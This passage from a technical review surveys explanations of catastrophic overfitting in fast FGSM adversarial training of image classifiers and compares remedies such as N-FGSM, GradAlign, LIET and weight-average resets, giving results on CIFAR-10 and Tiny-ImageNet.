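Local linearity also suggested a reason why a random start helps. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations, and clipping after a random start makes them shorter on average. At the recommended settings, the perturbations' typical ℓ2 length matches that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM training with that smaller step reached 45.4% robust accuracy with early stopping, close to the 45.6% for random-start training. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because a later method avoids the collapse with larger perturbations, as Ortiz-Jimenez,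 de Jorge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*.

### Distortion along the attack direction

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, looked only at the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart. They took the images that the network classifies correctly at both ends of the line. Their measure, distortion, is the share of these images that the network misclassifies somewhere in between:

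f(x + kδ) ≠ y for some k between 0 and 1

They estimated it by testing 100 points on each line. A distorted network might label a photograph correctly after the full step of eight brightness levels but wrongly after a step of three. One-step training never uses the point at three levels, but PGD can stop there because it takes small steps.

In a 200-epoch run with random-start FGSM at 8/255, distortion appeared at epoch 22, the same epoch in which accuracy under seven-step PGD dropped. Distortion vanished around epoch 45, and robustness came back. Around epoch 72, distortion returned and robustness fell again, this time for the rest of the run. Networks trained with two-step PGD or TRADES never showed distortion.

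High distortion is almost another description of the collapse, since it means that the full step fails to fool the network where a shorter one succeeds. Kim and colleagues got a more informative result by changing the training. They kept the FGSM direction but perturbed each image by the shortest step that fooled the network, or by the full step if none did. This prevented the collapse, so the direction from a single gradient is good enough if the step length can vary. According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, however, the resulting networks are less robust than they could be.

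Alignment and distortion don't explain why training would bend the loss surface, so researchers looked for an explanation in what the network learns.

### The perturbation as a clue to the label

Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that an FGSM perturbation can reveal the label used to compute it, an effect known as label leaking. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also happens in collapsed networks. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label, ran FGSM as if that label were true, and checked whether the network then predicted the random label. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and a working attack should push the success rate below that, because FGSM moves the image away from the given label.

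After the collapse, the network trained at 16/255 predicted the random label more than 90% of the time, and the one trained at 8/255 did so about 40% of the time. The collapsed networks were responding more to the perturbation than to the picture, at least at the larger radius. When He and colleagues increased the step gradually, small perturbations lowered the network's confidence in the label used for the attack, and perturbations close to ε raised it. Kim and colleagues had measured this pattern as distortion.

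He and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that detects the perturbation. The first layer of a ResNet-18 has 64 channels, each the output of one filter. Removing the channel with the most variable output cut a collapsed network's FGSM accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0% and changed its clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Doing the same to a network that had not collapsed lowered its FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. When they resumed training without the channel, robustness to PGD soon returned, but the network later collapsed again. The removed channel had carried the information the network used to detect the perturbation, and further training evidently produced a replacement.

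*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu et al., 2024) also locates the problem in the early layers. In a network trained at 16/255, these layers became sensitive first, and the largest singular values of their filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify its input, nearly tripled. Removing the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers reduced FGSM accuracy by 22 points. The paper describes the effect on PGD accuracy as a partial recovery, but PGD accuracy rose only to 2.65%, since removing a shortcut does not restore robust features that the network has lost.

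A better search for perturbations does not necessarily prevent catastrophic overfitting. He et al. started each training attack with seven steps of PGD and then added the usual full-sized step, but the network still collapsed at 16/255. Networks trained with several steps of 12/255 or more also collapsed.

### Planting a shortcut in the data

Most of these studies watched a collapse or repaired one. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues caused one. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with one pattern for each class, so that an image x with label y became

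x + β v(y)

The pattern v(y) consists of broad patches with values of +1 and −1, and β sets its strength. They trained on these images with FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255, where ordinary CIFAR-10 training did not collapse. The outcome depended on how β compared with ε:

- With β far below ε, the network ignored the patterns and became about as robust as usual.
- With β far above ε, the patterns alone were enough to classify even attacked images, and robustness was high.
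- With β close to ε, training collapsed and PGD accuracy fell to zero.

In the last case, the pattern is an excellent clue on clean images but unreliable under attack, so a robust network has to combine it with the picture. The result was the same on four other datasets, in a wider network, and with ℓ2 perturbations.

In the opposite test, they removed anything resembling the patterns from each image before adding the patterns, so that the two no longer interfered with each other. Training did not collapse at any of the same settings.

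Measurements of curvature, or how quickly the input gradient changes, suggest how the collapse develops. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, curvature rose steeply at first under both PGD and FGSM training. PGD training then brought it under control, while under FGSM training it exploded around epoch 8 and ended 100 times higher. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer three stages:

1. To become robust, the network combines easy features with harder ones, and this makes its loss more curved.
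2. The curvature makes FGSM miss the damaging perturbations.
3. With no effective attack left in training, the network can drop the harder features and rely on the easy ones.

Before the collapse, the network could still classify many original CIFAR-10 images without the patterns, but its accuracy on them fell afterwards, which fits the third stage.

This is the best causal evidence so far, because the experiments both produced and prevented collapse by changing only the data. It also gives a reason for the curvature, which the linearity account lacked. On unmodified CIFAR-10, which has no planted feature, the curvature increases sharply in the same way, but the features responsible are unknown. Fine detail is one candidate. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered it out of the images, FGSM training at 8/255 reached 47.0% robust accuracy instead of zero, while clean accuracy fell from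 85.6% to 81.1%. At 16/255, filtering the images did not help.

### The backdoor comparison

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images so that the trained network gives a chosen label whenever the trigger appears. A related technique adds patterns to all the images but leaves their labels correct, so the network learns the patterns instead of the pictures and does badly on clean images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that catastrophic overfitting is a weak, accidental version of the second technique, with FGSM supplying the triggers.

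If so, perturbations for the same class should have something in common. Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and penalised perturbations that resembled it. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 16/255, the penalty raised final accuracy under PGD-10 from 0.0% to 34.0%, although accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.8%. The penalty also prevented catastrophic overfitting in a second 18-layer network and on CIFAR-100.

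Another of their measurements fits the theory less well. Perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, which did not collapse. The network's predictions on the FGSM perturbations were more uniform, but that is not evidence of a shared trigger. The penalty may work simply because it disturbs the perturbations, whether or not they contain a trigger.

Two other interventions came from defences against backdoors. Collapsed networks had some weights far from their layer's average, so the first intervention penalised these outliers. It prevented the collapse in all three runs at 16/255, whereas an ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not. Zhao and colleagues also found that the second, an epoch of training on clean images, could bring a network out of the collapse, but the collapse tended to return, as it did after He and colleagues removed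 a channel.

In the same experiments, all three runs with GradAlign at 16/255 collapsed, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported success at that radius with five seeds. The training set-ups differed, so an intervention that works in one of these studies may fail in another.

### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that help identify more than one class, such as wheels for cars and trucks. A network's score for a class is a weighted sum of the features in its last hidden layer. For each class, Wei and colleagues averaged each feature's contribution to the score over attacked test images of that class. They then took the cosine between the lists of averages for each pair of classes and added up the positive values. With ten classes and each pair counted in both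 orders, the sum could be at most 90.

In PGD training, the sum was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training, after robust overfitting had lowered robust accuracy from 47.8% to 42.5%. In one-step training, the sum fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting. Wei and colleagues conclude that the loss of shared features is one mechanism behind both kinds of overfitting.

The evidence does not fully support this claim for catastrophic overfitting. Wei and colleagues computed the lists on attacked images, and a successful attack scrambles an image's features, so a network that had lost its robustness for any other reason could also get a low score. They did not test whether preserving shared features during one-step training prevents the collapse, so the low score may be only a symptom.

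### Weight drift

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the weights instead of the perturbations. The study relies on weight averaging, which keeps a second copy of the network and moves it slightly towards the current weights w after every update:

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

The last 100 updates make up only about 5% of the average w̄, so it responds slowly to sudden changes. Training continues from w and does not use the average.

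Pan trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With three random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Every 100 batches, Pan saved both sets of weights and, before testing them, recomputed the averages used in batch normalisation, without which the averaged network does no better than chance. These are the results for two checkpoints 100 batches apart, on either side of the collapse:

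| | Current weights, before | Current weights, after | Averaged weights, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

The network became better at classifying clean images while it lost most of its robustness. More frequent measurements showed that the cosine in the last row fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Checking once per epoch would miss this warning. After the drop, testing with a weak attack would be misleading, because accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86%.

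Pan next examined the weights between the two copies by moving in a straight line from the average to the current weights:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

At α = 0 the network has the averaged weights, and at α = 1 the current ones. Pan took twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the training attack at points along the line between each pair. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every line. But on the six lines from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 lost between 69% and 77% of its starting value, with the sharpest drop beginning at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8. A 73% loss, for example, would take accuracy from 45% to about 12%.

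Each weight update follows the slope of the training loss. The loss is nearly flat along these lines, so training does almost nothing to bring the weights back. Pan concludes that the network drifted out of the robust region along these flat lines rather than finding a better solution.

The 7.5% figure may make the loss look flatter than it is. Pan's training used strong label smoothing, which assigns part of the target probability to the wrong classes. With ten classes, even a perfect network then has a loss of roughly 1.5, while one that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is a sizable part of the difference between these values. The flatness also depends on the attack. The loss stays level under FGSM because FGSM no longer finds the damaging perturbations, but it rises under a stronger attack.

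Pan's argument for why the averaged weights stay robust assumes that the harmful movement has no lasting direction, so averaging cancels it. Pan acknowledges that this fails for plain FGSM training, the method used for these measurements, because its weights keep moving in one direction and eventually pull the average with them. In published records of eleven collapsed CIFAR-10 runs with various methods, the average collapsed in four, between 6 and 24 epochs after the current weights, and in nine collapsed CIFAR-100 runs it collapsed every time. Something must be steadily pushing the weights in plain FGSM training, and it could be the pull of easy features described by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues.

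Pan also tested the explanation by resetting the weights to their average. This restored a different one-step method but could not restore plain FGSM training to the same level.

### Where the explanations fit together and where they conflict

Much of this evidence fits into one sequence. The network tends to rely on easy features, combining them with harder ones increases curvature, and gradient alignment falls until FGSM misses the worst perturbations. The training loss then barely reflects the loss of robustness, so training doesn't correct it. Distortion shows this failure along a line in image space, and Pan's interpolation shows it along a line in weight space.

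The interventions do not all support this sequence equally well. GradAlign, variable step lengths and the two penalties from Zhao and colleagues each prevented a collapse in at least one set-up. These results show that a collapse can be stopped at several points, but not which change comes first. A penalty also usually affects more than the property it targets. Only the planted patterns produced a collapse at radii where training had been stable. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) suggests another starting point by linking the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates.

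Researchers disagree about what FGSM perturbations contain after the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call them meaningless because they no longer point along the planted patterns, and Pan describes the network as training on effectively clean images. In contrast, a study by He and colleagues found that the perturbations encode labels. Both accounts could be right, since a perturbation unrelated to any visible feature can still encode the label for the network that produced it. At large radii, clean accuracy supports the finding that perturbations encode labels. In the tests by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, plain FGSM training at 16/255 ended with 76.3% clean accuracy, far below what training on clean images would give. At 8/255 the encoding is weaker, and Pan's description is more accurate.

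It is also uncertain which layers are damaged. Lin and colleagues and He and colleagues traced the damage to the first layers, while Pan found that the change in the weights was spread widely, with eight large groups of weights in the later layers making up 58% of it. Those layers contain most of a ResNet-18's weights, so a large total change there is weak evidence of which layers matter. When Pan restored the most changed groups to their earlier values, PGD accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

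Catastrophic overfitting affects some images before others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that training collapses at smaller step sizes on images with large input gradients than on images with small gradients. Pan found that the first images to lose their robustness were those the network had classified correctly by the smallest margin before it collapsed. In a second, independently trained network, images lost their robustness in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

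Nearly all of these results come from small residual networks on small images, often with three to five seeds. Pan had no collapses in four runs with the reset, but the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. Larger images may behave differently. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet runs at 2/255 and 4/255, which did not collapse, alignment declined gradually.

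## 2020 to 2026: changes to the training step that prevent the collapse

One-step training collapses when a single gradient step stops finding damaging perturbations. Most remedies change one part of the training step: the noise, the starting point, the gradient, the loss or the weights. A useful remedy must take much less computation than ten-step PGD training, which needs eleven forward and backward passes per weight update, compared with two for FGSM.

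### More noise and no clipping

Random-start FGSM draws its noise from the same cube as the attack and clips the total change to ε. To strengthen the noise, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, drew it from a larger range and stopped clipping. Their method, N-FGSM, works as follows:

1. Draw each entry of the noise η uniformly between −2ε and 2ε, and add it to the image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the noisy image.
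3. Move every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Update the weights on the result, without clipping it.

The perturbation is therefore

δ = η + ε sign(∇L(θ, x + η, y))

With strong noise, clipping would cancel part of the gradient step. Suppose that ε is 8/255, the noise has raised a pixel value by 12 brightness levels, and the gradient there is positive. The step takes the value to 20 levels above the original, and clipping brings it back to 8. Clipping the noise alone would also have given 8, so the step has no effect. With noise of up to 16 levels, this would happen to about a quarter of the pixel values.

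De Jorge and colleagues think of the noise as data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as mirrored or shifted ones. The attack starts from the noisy copy at full strength, just as it would from a mirrored one. On this view, there is no reason to clip the result around the original image or to keep the noise below ε.

The resulting perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as those of plain FGSM in the ℓ2 norm. The extra length does little harm to clean accuracy, because random noise lowers it much less than an attack of the same size. The noise and the gradient step are both necessary, since noise alone protects only at small radii and enlarging the gradient step without noise still ends in collapse. At ε = 8/255 with a gradient step of 10/255, training collapsed with noise of up to 4/255 but reached 49.7% robust accuracy with noise of up to 8/255.

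De Jorge and colleagues compared several remedies on CIFAR-10 by training a PreActResNet-18 with each one and testing it against fifty-step PGD. The last column of the table gives the computation needed for training as a multiple of FGSM's. Later paragraphs explain the last three methods in the table.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
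| Random-start FGSM | 84.05% | 46.08% | 76.66% | 0.00% | 1 |
| N-FGSM | 80.58% | 48.12% | 63.18% | 27.67% | 1 |
| ZeroGrad | 82.62% | 47.08% | 75.42% | 13.06% | 1 |
| MultiGrad | 82.33% | 47.29% | 71.42% | 16.35% | 2 |
| GradAlign | 81.90% | 48.14% | 61.30% | 26.64% | 3 |

N-FGSM was about as robust as GradAlign with a third of the computation, but its clean accuracy at 8/255 was 3.5 points lower than that of random-start FGSM. It needed little tuning. The default noise range worked in most tests, though a wide network at 16/255 needed noise of up to 4ε, and some SVHN runs at large radii needed other changes. On a long training schedule, N-FGSM did not collapse, but robust overfitting lowered its robust accuracy from 48.5% to 36.6%.

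On ImageNet at 6/255, plain FGSM training collapsed but random-start training did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's single-seed result was the reverse. N-FGSM reached 17.1% robust accuracy in this setting, slightly above random-start FGSM's 16.5%.

The evidence on N-FGSM conflicts at larger radii. De Jorge and colleagues reported 20.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20/255 and 15.3% at 24/255, but De Palma and colleagues saw N-FGSM runs collapse at both radii with the same kind of network and the same schedule length. When they trained a seven-layer network for 160 epochs, N-FGSM averaged 7.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 and 0.2% at 24/255. The five runs at 16/255 varied widely, so some probably avoided collapse.

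Randomising the length of the perturbation also helps. De Jorge and colleagues multiplied each random-start FGSM perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1, and training did not collapse at any radius they tried. The variable step length of Kim and colleagues did worse in the same tests, with 33.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 1.9% at 16/255, and it takes extra forward passes. *SORA* describes a method that chooses step sizes by reinforcement learning.

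### Informed starting points

Instead of starting from noise, the attack can start from a perturbation that worked earlier in training. Prior-guided initialisation, or FGSM-PGI, stores a perturbation p for every training image and uses it the next time that image comes up:

δ = clip( p + α sign(∇L(θ, x + p, y)), −ε, ε )

The program then updates p using a running total of the image's past gradients. This effectively spreads the attack's steps over many epochs, giving some of the benefit of a multi-step attack with only one input gradient per update. FGSM-PGI also penalises differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and the final perturbed image.

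Storing all these perturbations takes a lot of memory. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) found that FGSM-PGI used 18.6 gigabytes of graphics memory on Tiny-ImageNet, four times the 4.6 gigabytes used by plain FGSM. The dataset has 100,000 training photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, so storing one perturbation per image at 32 bits per number takes about 4.9 gigabytes alone.

A perturbation stored for one image also has to work on many versions of it, which makes it less precise for each version, because training programs usually crop and mirror the images at random in each epoch. The stored perturbation is therefore a small-scale universal perturbation, meaning a single pattern that raises the loss on many different inputs.

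FGSM-UAP uses this idea directly and starts the attack from universal perturbations that it updates during training. It needs far fewer stored patterns, so its memory use on Tiny-ImageNet was almost the same as plain FGSM's. But updating the patterns takes computation, and training took about as long as with FGSM-PGI.

Both kinds of informed start work well at 8/255 but have failed at 16/255. In CIFAR-10 experiments at 16/255 reported with LIET, a remedy described below, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP both ended with 88% accuracy on clean images and about 0.1% or less under AutoAttack.

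### Dropping small gradient entries

In coordinates where the gradient is almost zero, FGSM's full-sized step barely increases the loss, and a tiny change in the gradient can reverse the step's direction. ZeroGrad sets the gradient entries that are smallest in magnitude to zero before taking the sign, so the attack step does not change those coordinates. For the gradient (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1), zeroing the smallest quarter of the entries changes the step from ε(1, −1, 1, 1) to ε(1, −1, 1, 0).

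Finding the smallest entries requires a sort, which adds almost no time to the two passes. But the trainer has to choose what share of the entries to drop, and de Jorge and colleagues had to tune this share separately for every radius and dataset. With this tuning, ZeroGrad avoided a complete collapse, but at 16/255 it had less than half the robust accuracy of N-FGSM. Its clean accuracy was 12 points higher, which suggests that the weakened attack was easier for the network to resist.

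MultiGrad, a related method, computes the gradient at three random points around the image, so it needs four passes per update. It worked at perturbation sizes up to 12/255, but its results at 14/255 and 16/255 varied so much between seeds that some runs must have collapsed.

### Penalties that keep the loss close to linear

GradAlign adds a penalty on low gradient alignment to the FGSM loss:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ (1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ))

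Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is random noise inside the cube, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty roughly triples the computation needed for FGSM training because it contains input gradients. Minimising it requires calculating how those gradients change with each weight, which means differentiating a derivative.

GradAlign is also harder to tune than N-FGSM. On the long CIFAR-10 schedule at 8/255, the default λ of 0.2 did not prevent the collapse, and de Jorge and colleagues had to raise it to 0.632. With a wide network on SVHN, they found no setting that worked well at radii of 6/255 or more. With each setting, the network gave nearly the same answer for every image in at least some runs.

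ELLE is a cheaper penalty on curvature. It picks two random points x₁ and x₂ in the cube and a point between them, then penalises

( L((1 − a)x₁ + ax₂) − (1 − a)L(x₁) − aL(x₂) )²

where a is between 0 and 1. If the loss is linear, this is zero. The formula uses only values of the loss, so there is no need to differentiate a gradient, and training on CIFAR-10 took about half as long as with GradAlign. But it is less dependable. In three CIFAR-10 runs by Pan and Yao, AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that one run collapsed.

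De Palma and colleagues instead penalised a rough upper bound on how much the network's outputs can vary inside the cube. Their penalty, ForwAbs, replaces every weight with its absolute value, removes the ReLU units and passes the width of the cube, 2ε, through the network. For a single unit with weights 2 and −1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6. Computing the bound takes one extra forward pass.

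The ForwAbs penalty prevented plain FGSM training from collapsing on CIFAR-10 even at 24/255. In the 160-epoch runs where N-FGSM alone averaged 0.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, adding the penalty raised the average to 14.4%, close to the 15.1% of ten-step PGD training. Tuning the penalty for the highest robustness greatly reduces clean accuracy. The penalty was less useful on CIFAR-100, where it reached 4.3% in the same kind of run, compared with 6.2% for ten-step PGD.

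### Keeping the outputs on clean and attacked images close

Other penalties compare the network's outputs before and after the attack, as TRADES does, but with a one-step attack. NuAT arranges the changes in the outputs for a whole batch in a matrix, with one row per image and one column per class, and penalises its nuclear norm:

L(θ, x, y) + λ ‖Z_clean − Z_attacked‖∗

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along each of its main directions. Suppose a batch has two images and two classes. If the attack changes the outputs by (1, 0) for both images, the nuclear norm is √2, or about 1.41. If it changes them by (1, 0) for one image and (0, 1) for the other, the norm is 2, although the sum of the squared changes is the same. For a given sum of squared changes, the penalty is therefore larger when the attack changes different images' outputs in different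 directions. Pan describes the opposite effect, a penalty on changes concentrated in a few directions.

NuAT needs the outputs on the clean images as well, which adds a third pass. It also fails at larger radii. In tests by de Jorge and colleagues on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 50.1% at 8/255 but 3.3% at 16/255. GAT, which penalises the squared difference between the outputs, fell from 51.0% to 1.3%. Both methods stopped collapsing when de Jorge and colleagues replaced their attacks with N-FGSM:

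| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 80.58% | 48.12% | 63.18% | 27.67% |
| N-FGSM with the GAT penalty | 78.28% | 51.80% | 65.48% | 27.87% |
| N-FGSM with the NuAT penalty | 74.61% | 51.12% | 52.79% | 29.19% |

The penalties therefore add robustness at 8/255, but at 16/255 the noise does most of the work of preventing the collapse.

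NuAT has also failed on harder datasets at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, its clean accuracy in Pan and Yao's runs was 26.6%, compared with 47.5% for N-FGSM. The penalty may have been too strong. One of Pan's methods, which includes the nuclear norm, scored 11.2% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 with the weight that had worked on CIFAR-10, and 26.1% with a quarter of that weight.

### Removing clues to the label

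In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues addressed label leaking by using an attack computed without the true label. LIET, from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025), still uses the true label to compute the attack but is designed to stop the network from exploiting the label information this leaves in the perturbation.

LIET starts from the finding by He and colleagues that, after the collapse, a perturbation can reveal the label used to compute it. The LIET experiments showed that a perturbation computed on one image, even a plain grey one, could make a collapsed network assign that label to other images. The effect was strong at 16/255 and close to absent at 8/255.

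LIET uses the grey picture to find the clues and counteract them:

1. For each class c, run FGSM on the grey picture as if c were its label, and keep the resulting pattern.
2. For each training image, take the pattern for its true label and add it to the image or subtract it, with equal probability.
3. Compute the FGSM perturbation from this starting point.
4. Train on the attacked image, with a penalty that keeps its outputs close to those on the clean image.

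The class pattern enters with a random sign, so the final perturbation contains less consistent information about the label. LIET also replaces part of each pattern with random noise, recomputes the patterns every 10 or 20 batches, and uses label smoothing.

LIET stores only one pattern per class, so it uses hardly more memory than FGSM. The penalty weight and the amount of smoothing needed different settings for different datasets or radii. LIET also avoided the collapse at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, with 25.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was only 52.7%. Multi-step PGD training with weight averaging had almost the same robustness and 71.1% clean accuracy. Because LIET combines several changes, its success is not strong evidence that label information causes the collapse, particularly at 8/255, where the clues hardly transferred.

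### Resetting the weights to their average

The running average of the weights often stays robust for some time after the current weights have collapsed, so Pan uses it as a backup. After each epoch, the program measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 images kept out of training. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the running average and continues training. It does this at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets.

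Pan chose the threshold from earlier runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. The choice can decide the outcome. With one random seed, training was identical under thresholds of 8 and 10 points until epoch 18. At 8, the program reset the weights after the first bad epoch, and the final network had 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 10, it reset them one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. Resetting the weights at epoch 18 with the same seed, but without any measurement, gave 49.99%, so the threshold matters mainly because it determines when the reset happens, and in practice nobody knows the right epoch in advance.

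Pan tested the rule with a training method that penalises both the nuclear norm and the squared difference between clean and attacked outputs. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, and none collapsed with it. Only one of the two seeds that stopped collapsing is evidence for the rule, because the program never reset the weights in the other seed's run. Pan notes that small additions to the program can change which seeds collapse. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the main runs never needed a reset.

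The rule failed on plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the current weights. The final accuracy was 38.34%, about the same as Pan and Yao got by keeping the best averaged network. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the program made 68 resets in 100 epochs. The rule also depends on the collapse showing up in accuracy on the held-out images. In one collapsed run without the rule, PGD-10 accuracy on those images stayed at 59%, while accuracy on the test images under fifty-step PGD fell to 25.6%.

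The resets add no computation if the trainer already measures PGD-10 accuracy every epoch to choose the best network. But Pan's underlying method needs three forward passes per update, and training on CIFAR-10 took 63 minutes. The four networks averaged 79.7% clean accuracy.

### Time, memory and clean accuracy

Pan and Yao tested the other remedies with the same networks and training schedules at 8/255. Pan also helped to develop LIET and the universal starts, which could bias the comparison, but the overheads below are easy to measure. Every method used label smoothing and weight averaging, so the clean accuracies are not comparable with those of de Jorge and colleagues.

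| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Minutes, CIFAR-10 | Clean, Tiny-ImageNet | Hours, Tiny-ImageNet | Gigabytes, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 33 | 40.0% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 32 | 47.5% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| ZeroGrad | 75.9% | 32 | 46.1% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 44 | 47.9% | 3.1 | 18.6 |
| FGSM-UAP | 80.6% | 43 | 49.4% | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 94 | 45.4% | 10.0 | 6.8 |
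| NuAT | 81.0% | 49 | 26.6% | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 43 | 44.8% | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 117 | 48.1% | 7.9 | 4.6 |

Plain FGSM has low clean accuracy here because Pan and Yao kept the network with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, a form of early stopping. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than the multi-step training it was meant to replace. LIET's clean accuracy was close to that of the other remedies on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it was 50.5%, compared with 56.6% for FGSM-PGI and 57.6% for PGD with weight averaging.

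## 2020 to 2026: one-step training in norms other than ℓ∞

Most of the collapses described so far happened in training against ℓ∞ attacks. One-step ℓ2 training seems more stable, which suggests that a different shape of step might prevent catastrophic overfitting without added noise or penalties. Changing the norm usually changes the length of the perturbation too, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

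### One-step ℓ2 training

In 2020, Goodwin and colleagues adapted random-start FGSM to the ℓ2 norm:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ℓ2 ball of radius ε.
2. Compute the input gradient there and move a distance of 1.5ε along it.
3. If the total change is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and update the weights on the result.

They trained 50-layer residual networks with this step and with seven steps of PGD, and compared the results. The radius was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups about 258,000 ImageNet photographs into broad classes such as dogs and fish. On Restricted ImageNet, one-step training took 40 hours and seven-step training took 128. Against twenty-step PGD, the one-step networks were more accurate at small test radii, and the seven-step networks were more accurate at large ones.

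This is weak evidence that ℓ2 training resists collapse. Goodwin and colleagues tested each network at its best epoch, which would hide a later collapse. The one-step CIFAR-10 network reached its best epoch about halfway through training. The perturbations were also small. An ℓ2 length of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image is the same as changing every value by 4.6/255, and a length of 3.0 on an ImageNet photograph is the same as changing every value by 2/255. Plain FGSM training is also stable at those ℓ∞ radii.

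Mehouachi and Jabari made a similar comparison in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025). Their wide CIFAR-10 network collapsed under ℓ∞ training at 8/255 but stayed stable under ℓ2 training at 32/255. That ℓ2 radius is only about a fourteenth of the ℓ2 length of an FGSM step of 8/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues made one-step ℓ2 training collapse by planting patterns in the training images.

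### Steps between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

Mehouachi and Jabari used the ℓp norm, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), to study the change between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. At p = 2, the ℓp norm is Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the norm approaches ℓ∞.

The best single step follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits the linearised gain in loss:

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The two sides are equal when every δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and |δᵢ|ᵖ is proportional to |gᵢ|^q. Taking the p-th root makes |δᵢ| proportional to |gᵢ|^(q/p), and q/p equals q − 1. Scaling the result to ℓp length ε gives

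δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q − 1)

At p = 2, q is also 2, and the formula gives the ℓ2 step along the gradient. As p grows, q approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0, and the formula becomes FGSM. These are the steps for g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1), as multiples of ε:

| p | Step |
|---|---|
| ∞ (FGSM) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| 32 | (0.99, −0.95, 0.93, 0.88) |
| 4 | (0.93, −0.65, 0.51, 0.30) |
| 2 | (0.94, −0.31, 0.16, 0.03) |

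A lower p mainly reduces the movement of coordinates with small gradients. ZeroGrad is similar, but it drops the smallest entries completely, while the ℓp step shrinks them gradually.

In the fixed-p experiments at ε = 8/255, training with p = 2 or p = 4 was stable, but the networks had only 20–40% accuracy under fifty-step ℓ∞ PGD. Training with a high p gave better robustness at first and then collapsed. No single p worked well on all three datasets. Training stayed stable up to a p of about 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10, collapsed from 16 upwards on CIFAR-100, and stayed stable at higher values on SVHN.

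### Gradient concentration

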